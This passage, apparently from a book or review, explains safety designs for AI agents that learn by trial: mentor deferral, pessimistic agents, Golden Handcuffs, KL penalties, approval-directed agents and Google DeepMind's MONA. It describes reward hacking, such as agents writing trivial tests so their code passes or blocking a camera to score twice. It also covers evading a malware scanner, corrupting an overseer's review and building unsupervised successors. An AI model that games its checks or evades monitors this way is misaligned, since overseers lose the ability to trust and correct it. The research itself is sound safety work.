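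Under Plaut and colleagues' bound, an agent needs 32,000 queries in a million steps, even with one-dimensional states. Kosoy's agent needs far fewer because it starts out knowing much more. It has a short list of hypotheses that is certain to include the truth about both the world and the mentor. It must also observe the state fully, and there must be finitely many states and actions.

Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor. If every action is safe, even a mentor who picks at random counts as sane. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would keep losing reward, while Kosoy's agent finds the best action. But it takes anything the mentor does as proof that the action is safe, so if a tired administrator runs "resync" once by mistake, the agent concludes that the command is harmless.

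### Deferring in order to learn

Kosoy's check works only if states recur, because it concerns what the mentor would do in the current state. Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything, designed an agent called Mentee for environments in which no situation repeats exactly. Mentee assigns a probability to every computable environment and to each of many possible mentor policies. At each step, it estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for the next step, the next two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor.

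Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, which limits how much it can learn. If it starts with 100 bits, for example, it can't expect to gain a whole bit on more than 100 occasions. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero. By then the agent can accurately predict the results of following the mentor, so it would notice if the mentor's approach would earn more. Its value therefore ends up at least as high as the mentor's. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

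The researchers tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells gave a reward three times out of four, and others were traps in which an agent lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee outscored both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7 percent of steps.

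Mentee leaves an action to the mentor only when the purpose is to learn. When it acts to earn reward, it follows its best guess and may do something entirely new because it wrongly expects a good result. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could destroy itself this way. A rule against first attempts therefore has to apply to everything the agent does, not only to what it does to learn.

### Assuming the worst

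Cohen and Hutter closed this gap with a pessimistic agent. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold $\beta$, such as 95 percent. It then picks the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest.

To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, weighted by probability, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every available policy has a worst case of zero. Real rewards are always above zero, so the agent never experiences a worst case of zero, though it considers one possible.

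Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety result, the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem, is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event that a program can detect within certain limits on time and memory. The designers don't have to know which event they are worried about or how to describe it.

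The proof pairs the real world with a twin that behaves identically until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. No observation before the event can distinguish the two, so the ratio of the agent's belief in the twin to its belief in the real world stays fixed. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin is always among the models that the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor.

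"High enough" can be very high. The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E \, w}$$

where $w$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model and $c_E$ is how likely the twin is relative to the truth. If $w$ is 1 in 1,000 and $c_E$ is 1 in 100, limiting the risk to 1 percent takes a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. With a $\beta$ of 0.95, the formula guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, because the extra data would raise the agent's belief in the true model.

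The agent can behave differently from its mentor even when the theorem holds. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads is worth 1 point while tails is worth half a point. However high $\beta$ is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, which improves on the mentor. But an outside observer will also eventually become 99 percent sure that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen with the mentor alone. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor probably will, in one of the rounds that the agent hands over. The theorem only limits who takes the last step towards an event, and the agent may have taken nearly all the earlier ones.

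### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result from a simpler design. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for a reward as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. The name comes from the high pay that keeps an employee from leaving a job.

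The agent normally follows the policy with the highest expected value according to its beliefs. Ebtekar and Cohen scale values so that a reward of 1 at every future step is worth 1 and a reward of $-L$ at every future step is worth $-L$. Let $p$ be the probability, in the agent's view, that permanent disaster has begun and every reward from now on will be $-L$. Otherwise the future is worth at most 1, so

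$$V \le (1-p) \cdot 1 + p \cdot (-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,p$$

The agent yields to a mentor whenever its value is $-1$ or lower. This must happen once $(L+1)p$ reaches 2, which means once

$$p \ge \frac{2}{L+1}$$

With $L$ at 199, the agent always yields once it sees a chance of at least 1 percent of permanent disaster. It may yield at a lower chance if it expects less than perfect rewards in the good case. For example, if it expected a reward of 0.6 per step, a 0.8 percent chance would be enough.

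$V$ is the value of the best available plan, so an agent with both a dangerous option and a safe one takes the safe one instead of handing control to the mentor. The mentor takes over when even the best plan looks too risky, and acts for one step before the agent checks again.

With this safety trigger alone, the agent would not learn good strategies that a mentor knows. So the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, for a longer stretch called a rollout. At step $t$, it starts a rollout with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the rollout lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, so rollouts gradually become rarer and longer.

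### What counts as new

The agent's estimate of $p$ comes from a "universal prior", which covers every environment that a program can simulate and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. These environments include twins like those of the pessimistic agent, which match the real world up to some moment and give a reward of $-L$ from then on. No past data can rule out a disaster that starts right now. The probability the agent assigns to one depends on how long a program must be to pick out the present moment.

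Ebtekar and Cohen measure this by "stopping complexity", the length of the shortest program that reads the record of everything the agent has done and observed, step by step, and stops at exactly this moment. "Stop when someone first runs 'resync'" is short, so that moment has a low stopping complexity and the agent assigns disaster a comparatively high probability. A routine moment needs a longer program. It might have to stop at the 48,213th time someone saves a file, and that number alone takes about 16 bits to write down. Each of these bits halves the weight of the corresponding twin, so an event seems less dangerous the more often it has happened.

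The measure can make an agent yield to the mentor when nothing unusual is happening. For example, "stop at step one million" is also a short program, so an agent with a large enough $L$ yields at step 1,000,000 regardless of the situation. This takes a little of the mentor's time but does no harm.

A more serious problem is that novelty depends only on the agent's record. Suppose the administrator has safely run a command hundreds of times, but last night an update that left no trace in the record made the command dangerous. The agent would still treat running it again as routine.

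The safety guarantee follows from the definition. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the record whether an event $E$ has just occurred. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the optimising policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. Unlike the theorem about the pessimistic agent, this one has no probability of failure, and the required $L$ doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is.

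But $L$ has to double for every extra bit in the event's description. An $L$ of 199 protects only against events that take less than 8 bits to describe, which is about one letter of ordinary text. The words "orders table deleted" take 160 bits at 8 bits per character, and an event with a description that long would need an $L$ of more than $10^{48}$.

The protection also weakens once a mentor has set a precedent. If $L$ is just large enough, the optimising policy may repeat an event after a mentor has caused it once. A larger $L$ requires more precedents. By Ebtekar and Cohen's formula, an $L$ a thousand times the minimum keeps the optimising policy from causing the event until mentors have done so 36 times. Setting $L$ well above the minimum would therefore protect against a mentor's occasional slip, which Kosoy's agent would take as permission.

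### How much of the mentor's time it takes

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent defers with "vanishing frequency". Their schedule determines how fast the rollouts become rare. Near step 1,000,000, with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent acting on its own has a 1 percent chance per step of starting a rollout, so it acts for an average of 99 steps between rollouts. Each rollout lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor takes about 230 of every 329 steps, or 70 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other points in the run. These figures are calculated from the schedule, not measured, and they leave out handovers for safety.

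| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of a rollout | Share of steps taken by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| $10^6$ | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| $10^9$ | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |
| $10^{15}$ | 0.001% | 576 | 0.6% |

At one step per second, the agent reaches step $10^6$ after 12 days and step $10^{12}$ after about 32,000 years. A shorter planning horizon helps because it shortens the rollouts. With a discount factor of 0.9, a mentor would take about 19 percent of the steps near step $10^6$.

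Handovers for safety are limited in total. Over an infinite run, their expected number is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

where $w$ is again the initial belief in the true environment. If that environment takes 100 bits to describe, $w$ is $2^{-100}$. With $L$ at 199 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is then about 1.4 million steps. It grows in proportion to $L$, so every extra bit of protection doubles it.

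With this help, the agent learns to match its best mentor. Over the first $T$ steps, its value is close to the best mentor's or higher, except on a number of steps of the order $T^{2/3}$, or very slightly more. For a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, but the constants in the full bound are enormous. The bound limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, each of which is at most 1, so it is informative only when it is smaller than $T$. In the example with 100 bits and a single mentor, that takes about $10^{21}$ steps. Each extra bit of safety doubles $L$, which makes any guarantee of competence take about 64 times as many steps. This is a worst-case bound, so an agent may learn much sooner.

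### What the handcuffs don't hold

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is uncomputable, because no program can work out its beliefs exactly. Cohen and Hutter had shown how to restrict the pessimistic agent to events that a program can check quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate their agent, since some research suggests that such networks also favour simple explanations. They haven't tested this, and a theorem about exact beliefs doesn't apply to an approximation that overlooks some of the twins.

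The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If a result has a simple enough description but would take more skill than any mentor has, the guarantee that prevents catastrophes also prevents that result. The agent can still surpass its mentors by making better use of familiar actions, as in the coin example, but it can't be the first to cure a disease if "the disease is cured" is a simple event. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors that have been formally verified as safe, but whoever verifies them would then face the original problem.

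The mentors have to be safe even in situations they didn't create, because the optimising policy chooses most of the steps that lead up to a handover. A good driver who takes the wheel halfway through a skid may still crash. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event under these conditions.

The last problem is that the agent might build a successor that doesn't yield to a mentor. When the agent yields, a mentor controls the agent but may be unable to stop the successor. If no mentor has ever started an independent program, then starting one is a new event, and a large enough $L$ rules it out. But administrators start programs every day on an ordinary server, so the guarantee would have to cover a narrower event, such as starting a program that pursues its own goals, and that event takes many more bits to describe.

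### Staying close to what a person would do

Developers of language models already use a looser version of the rule. When they train a model on rewards, they usually penalise it for moving away from a "base policy", a model trained only to predict text, most of it written by people. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the base policy $b$:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}$$

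If the base policy takes an action one time in 1,000 and the new policy always takes it, the penalty is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. The penalty is infinite if the base policy never takes the action.

If the base policy were a trusted person, this penalty would firmly prevent the agent from doing anything the person would never do. In practice, the base policy only imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a careful imitator in a new situation can't be certain what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives deleting the backups a probability of one in a million, a policy that always deletes them incurs a penalty of only 13.8 nats. Training on rewards can then find such actions and make them more likely.

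The paper's main theorem makes this precise for an ideal imitator with a universal prior. Once any event has happened for the first time, some policy gets almost the maximum reward with a limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward, not on how safely the person behaved. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that haven't happened yet, and it does so more slowly than any unbounded computable function grows. In Golden Handcuffs, a simple new event is the signal to hand over to a mentor, whereas an agent that only has to stay close to an imitation can use the same event to pursue almost the maximum reward.

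Cohen, Bengio and colleagues looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from that policy to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the 20 nats, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction with moderate success.

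With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can do with certainty something the base policy would do one time in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained base model above the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, although the budget per word was smaller. A small budget was enough to allow a permanent change, as with the budget for lost reward that allowed a website's ruin.

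The experiment shows that a trained model can follow a simple pattern far from human behaviour while staying within a fairly tight limit. Silence is a mild failure, however, and the theorem also relies on the highest-scoring behaviour being simple in general, which the experiment doesn't show.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It considers every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, the agent might have three models of the database administrator:

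| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run "resync" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Rebuild the table by hand | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The lowest values add up to 0.7, and the agent uses the remaining 0.3 as its probability of asking for help. It never runs "resync" itself, because one plausible model implies that the administrator never would. The designers can make it as likely as they like that the true model of the person is among the plausible ones. If it is, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person. The probability of asking shrinks over time, fast enough that the sum of its cubes over an infinite run is finite.

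This agent has to stay near human behaviour at every step, whereas Golden Handcuffs lets the agent maximise reward freely until something new comes up. Ebtekar and Cohen can derive the stricter rule as a special case. If the mentors are short programs, "doing what no mentor would do" is a simple event, and a large enough $L$ prevents it. With human mentors, who are not short programs, $L$ would have to be unimaginably large.

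The cautious imitator is uncomputable too, and nobody has found an efficient approximation. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the full set of plausible ones. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

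## Training agents on approval of their plans

The cautious imitator only does what a person plausibly would do. An agent has more freedom if it may do anything a person would approve of, because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have made themselves. Some researchers therefore put approval into the agent's objective. The overseer scores actions instead of stopping them, and the agent tries to take actions that score well.

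### Doing what the overseer would rate highest

In *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay hosted on Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Before each move, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every available action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes whichever action it expects to lead to the best outcome. In chess, it would play the moves most likely to win, while Arthur would play the moves that Hugh would consider good.

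Christiano argues that this can be useful even if Hugh is a poor player. The ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh doesn't have to give them, and one person can oversee many agents. Arthur can also estimate the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought, with powerful computers and a team of assistants. Hugh can judge smaller decisions too, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next, and billions of sensible small decisions could add up to much better chess than Hugh's own.

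Christiano expects approval-directed agents to fail more gently than goal-directed ones. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its owners would correct it. If an approval-directed agent's overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, and the overseer soon notices. Approval also lets people postpone decisions. The designers of a goal-directed agent have to choose a goal that will still be right in situations nobody has imagined, whereas an overseer can form an opinion when the situation arises.

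The ratings still have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for an unnecessary detour, driving has an expected rating of about −9, and Arthur takes the detour. Christiano also suggests that Hugh rate crossing highly only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, which would give Arthur no reason to find out by driving across.

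### Judging an agent that is smarter than the judge

Christiano later described a training procedure with two learning programs, A and B, in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*. A proposes an action, and 99 percent of the time the agent takes it immediately. In the remaining 1 percent, B inspects the proposal and may challenge it. If B does, a human operator decides whether the proposal was good and whether the challenge was justified. Each program gains or loses a point accordingly, and A must propose again. The operator can call on more agents of the same kind for help, and B inspects everything those agents propose.

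The agent learns only from the proposals the operator scores, so it learns to act as if the operator would score every one. This saves a lot of labour, because the operator inspects only about 100 of 10,000 actions. But random checks, like random requests for help, would miss most catastrophes, so an owner who fears irreversible errors would still need to require approval before every action.

When the agent is smarter than the operator, the procedure relies on three uncertain assumptions. The first is that the agent is almost as good at explaining its actions as at choosing them. The second is that the operator and the assistants can tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one. The third is that no program learns to corrupt the review, for example by threatening the operator or attacking the operator's computer.

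Christiano is least sure about attacks on the review. If A lies to the operator, B or an assistant can point out the lie, but they can't help if an attack registers approval before the operator consults them. An earlier version of the proposal filtered every message through a slightly less capable program. Christiano dropped it because A and B might find ways to communicate with the filter. The operator can also discover weaknesses by running the review and seeing what goes wrong, but this is itself learning by trial, so it doesn't work for failures that must not happen even once.

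### Predicting results instead of observing them

Critics object that judging plans is too hard for the overseer. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who won a game, but only a strong player can say which moves were good. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer recognises a good result and the agent works out which actions led to it, whereas an overseer who approves plans has to predict the result. Defenders reply that some decisions take decades to show results, so somebody has to predict those results anyway in order to reward the agent. They also expect overseers with AI assistants to know more than the agent in training.

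Another objection is that approval and reward are mathematically interchangeable. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that follows. The reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

gives a far-sighted agent the same preferences as $M$ gives a short-sighted one. For example, if the overseer's approval of an action is 5, the best approval available in the next state is 4, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward is $5 - 3.6 = 1.4$. A far-sighted agent adds back the 3.6 it expects later and again values the action at 5. So approval doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks only about the present. If the overseer rates actions by their distant consequences, the agent may have to think about those consequences to predict the ratings.

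The reply is that people make different mistakes when they write rewards than when they rate actions. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward mistakenly includes 100 points for covering its own dirt sensor. A far-sighted robot will cross the building to find tape. If an overseer instead mistakenly approves of covering the sensor but sees no point in crossing the building for tape, the mistake matters only when the robot is already holding the tape. An error in a reward can influence every step the agent takes toward the rewarded outcome, while an error in approval affects only the action the overseer misjudged. This argument doesn't refute the equivalence, but it gives a reason to expect a flawed overseer to do less damage by rating actions than by rewarding outcomes.

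### The MONA objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this advantage into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough to hack the reward, so each may look harmless to the overseer.

Ordinary training picks the action with the highest sum of immediate and later rewards:

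$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a} \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j) \right] \right)$$

The sum on the right gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive much later. A myopic, or short-sighted, agent ignores that sum:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a} \; r(s_i, a)$$

Such an agent has no reason to set up a trick, but it has no reason to prepare anything useful either. A myopic cleaning robot would never fetch a mop, because fetching a mop doesn't clean anything. MONA therefore adds the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later:

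$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a} \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the forecast, which Farquhar and colleagues call non-myopic approval. For the cleaning robot, leaving out discounting, the numbers might look like this:

| Action | Immediate reward | Later reward | Overseer's forecast | Total in ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
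| Wipe by hand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch the mop | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Fetch the tape | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Ordinary training teaches the robot to fetch the tape and cover its sensor, while under MONA it learns to fetch the mop. Fetching the tape gets no credit because the overseer can't see what it would be good for, so the overseer doesn't have to suspect the trick or even know that the sensor has a weakness. The forecast for the mop is slightly wrong, but the mop still ranks first.

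Unlike the shields and vetoes described earlier, which stop a dangerous trial before it happens, MONA lets the trial go ahead and controls what the agent learns from it. The robot may still fetch the tape at random during training and collect the 100 points, but MONA doesn't credit those points to fetching the tape. The trial may already have done damage by the time the agent learns from it, so the training still needs a sandbox or a gate.

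### Why the overseer must not look at the result

An overseer could make better forecasts by waiting to see the outcome. In the example, the overseer would see the robot receive 100 points after fetching the tape and conclude that the tape was useful. The overseer would then be giving the early step credit for the later reward, as ordinary training does, and the robot would still learn the trick.

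Approval must therefore depend on how good an action seems beforehand. The forecast can still take a lot of work, and an overseer could even commission a research project on a single action. The agent may also explain its plan first, though this gives it a chance to win approval with a persuasive but false explanation. Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, listed here roughly from the safest to the least safe:

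| Source of approval | What the agent can still exploit |
|---|---|
| The overseer judges whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | A misjudgement of that action |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | A misjudgement of that action, over a wider range of plans |
| A better forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | A trick that the forecaster foresees but doesn't report as a trick |
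| The overseer finishes the task, for real or in a simulation, and scores the result | Actions that nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Any trick that works in the simulation |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Everything that ordinary training allows |

The researchers expect that basing approval on the overseer's own prediction will be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. In an experiment with simulated loan applications, MONA kept a language model from basing its decisions on nationality, but the model did so again when approval depended on the result of a fixed model finishing the task. The prediction market has a similar weakness. Traders who noticed the tape trick would correctly predict a high score, and an overseer who saw only their prediction would approve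 the plan.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards. They use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the agent's objective.

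In ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state until the task ends. All the rewards along the way count, so the agent has a control incentive over all those states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. The agent has a control incentive over those two and over the state its action directly produces, but not over any later state or reward.

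This leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval of its current action. For example, an overseer may forecast good results from fetching the tape if they believe it is for mending the mop.

The theorem also describes what training rewards, which isn't necessarily what the trained agent pursues. Farquhar and colleagues cite a warning by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a short-sighted training process can still produce an agent that plans for itself. A language model may also have a "character" from earlier training that leads it to use tricks MONA never rewarded. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. One possible solution, which MONA doesn't attempt, was to apply approval to the agent's thinking as well, so that Arthur runs a calculation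 only if Hugh would approve of it.

An agent may also start a trick by accident because the trick's first step looks useful. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out, but consider it much less dangerous than training that searches for such tricks.

A further theorem shows that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's forecasts are perfect. Another shows that if the forecasts state how well a particular expert would do after each action, the MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. The agent can outperform a perfect copy of the expert because it can choose a better action whenever the forecasts reveal one.

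### Tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and its tasks were short Python programming problems. For each problem, the agent wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This setup represents future tasks so complex that people need the agent's help to measure its success.

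The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose an agent can write either ten thorough tests, of which its program will pass seven, or ten trivial ones, of which it will pass all ten. Ignoring the length penalty, the total score is $0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8$ with the thorough tests and $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ with the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the extra 0.3 to the choice of trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by making them easier.

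Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems and kept 500 others for evaluation. Both kinds of agent became better programmers over the first 300 to 400 training steps, but after about 500 steps the ordinary agents were cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list of numbers, one ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the input list unchanged, while a MONA agent's program sorted it. Later in training, the ordinary agents repeated one test ten times and wrote programs that always gave the same answer.

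The ordinary agents looked better on the tests they wrote themselves, but independent tests showed that the MONA agents wrote much better programs. Both groups had trained on the same scores, and both tried the trick of writing easy tests, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The researchers had designed the task to bring out this behaviour. They told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because without that instruction it was already too good to improve. The length penalty of 0.002 points per character probably encouraged the trick too, since returning a list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which saves 0.016 points. The experiment shows that the difference in credit can decide whether a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training leads to cheating elsewhere. MONA only removed the pressure to make tests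 easier here. It did not reward thorough tests, so it may not have helped a model that wrote trivial ones from the start.

### Blocking the camera

A second experiment, Camera Dropbox, tested longer plans in a simple four-by-four grid world. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole. Pushing in a single box in six steps earns 0.94 points, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in fifteen steps earns 1.85.

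To simulate the overseer, the researchers computed a policy that does the task as intended and used the value of each situation under that policy as the forecast. With this approval, an agent that optimised only one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended. Agents that optimised further ahead learned to block the camera.

The researchers then added random errors to the forecasts. The one-step agent now did the intended task less reliably, and agents needed to optimise further ahead to perform well. Even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without cheating. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe because the trick took longer. In practice, nobody knows how many steps an undiscovered trick takes, so designers would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

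MONA also worked when training started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. The network learned to do the intended task instead. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely keep it from discovering the trick.

All of this relied on an overseer that already had a perfect solution. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that overseer with a learned one. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of cheating, and the difference between the estimates served as approval.

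| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that Google DeepMind released, which Heath checked without training new agents. The third comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero may reflect poor training more than good oversight. A longer run could have produced a competent agent or a cheating one. The learned overseer also needed known examples of cheating, although MONA is meant for tricks that nobody has noticed.

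### Move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned Go partly by playing against itself, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to the experts watching, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. An overseer rating the move beforehand would have predicted a poor result, and MONA would have trained AlphaGo to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

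AlphaGo could safely learn moves that nobody understood because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Few other tasks have such a clear measure of success. If an agent running a business reports record profits from a plan nobody understands, it may have found a brilliant strategy or a way to falsify the accounts, and the reported profit would look the same either way. Training with MONA means giving up the brilliant strategy to avoid teaching the agent the fraud. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the agent's ability to excel in new ways and the strength of the evidence that its actions do good.

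How much performance an agent loses when it is trained on approval depends on how well people can understand a plan once someone explains it. If AlphaGo could have shown the experts how the game was likely to continue, they might have approved of move 37 before it was played. A MONA agent can therefore surpass its overseer wherever checking an idea is much easier than having it. The loss is greatest for plans whose merit becomes clear only after they are carried out. For those plans, an overseer who relies on the agent's explanation also has the least protection against an explanation that is persuasive but false.

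### How large a step to approve

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognises each of the ten tests and prints the expected answer. Writing this program takes only one step, so MONA would reward it like any other program that passes. Similarly, a chatbot can earn a high rating by flattering the user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with other methods that help overseers judge single actions.

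The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough that an overseer can judge each one and no single step can do unacceptable damage. For a weak agent, a step might be fairly long. For an agent far more capable than people, even a short step might be too long, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short it would have to be. A user who approves a coding agent's plan for an afternoon's work is approving a very large step.

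The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought that people could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so better monitoring would be a smaller sacrifice than giving up performance. But they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as rewards in ordinary training. Suppose an agent trained to earn money discovers that it can email ransomware, but it loses points whenever a scanner catches the malicious code. It may learn to compress the code until the scanner no longer recognises it, much as the *Road Runner* agent found a way to die that the Blocker missed. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because an overseer would see no benefit in compressing the code.

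Farquhar and colleagues compare a weak monitor used in this way to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They would make an exception to their advice if even rare, disguised failures were unacceptable and nobody fully trusted the monitor. They also think developers may eventually need MONA for much stronger systems, whose tricks people can no longer detect or correct in time.

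Developers already train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, which is much the same as short-sighted approval. MONA would make more difference for agents that take many steps and learn from the final result. But Farquhar and colleagues tested language models only on tasks with two steps, and Heath's learned overseer worked only in the grid world. An agent that repairs software may run hundreds of commands, and under MONA someone would have to forecast the value of each command, or each small group of commands, without seeing whether the repair worked.

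## Permission systems in software agents

Companies that sell coding agents build a permission check into the "harness", the program that surrounds the language model and executes its commands. They don't try to forecast the value of every command. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of such software, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing the harness rather than the model.

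Two harnesses have detailed public documentation: Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Both can run on a programmer's own computer, where a command may reach every file, account and server that the programmer can reach. Between them they use five kinds of gate:

| Gate | What triggers it | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt per action | Most edits, commands and network requests | The action doesn't run |
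| Standing rules | A command that matches a written pattern | A deny rule blocks the command without asking anyone |
| Plan approval | A finished plan, before any edits | The agent goes on planning |
| Sandbox | An attempt to leave the permitted folders or use the network | The command fails, or the agent asks to run it outside |
| Classifier | Actions that the rules and the list of safe tools don't settle | The agent receives a reason and looks for another way |

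### Prompts and standing rules

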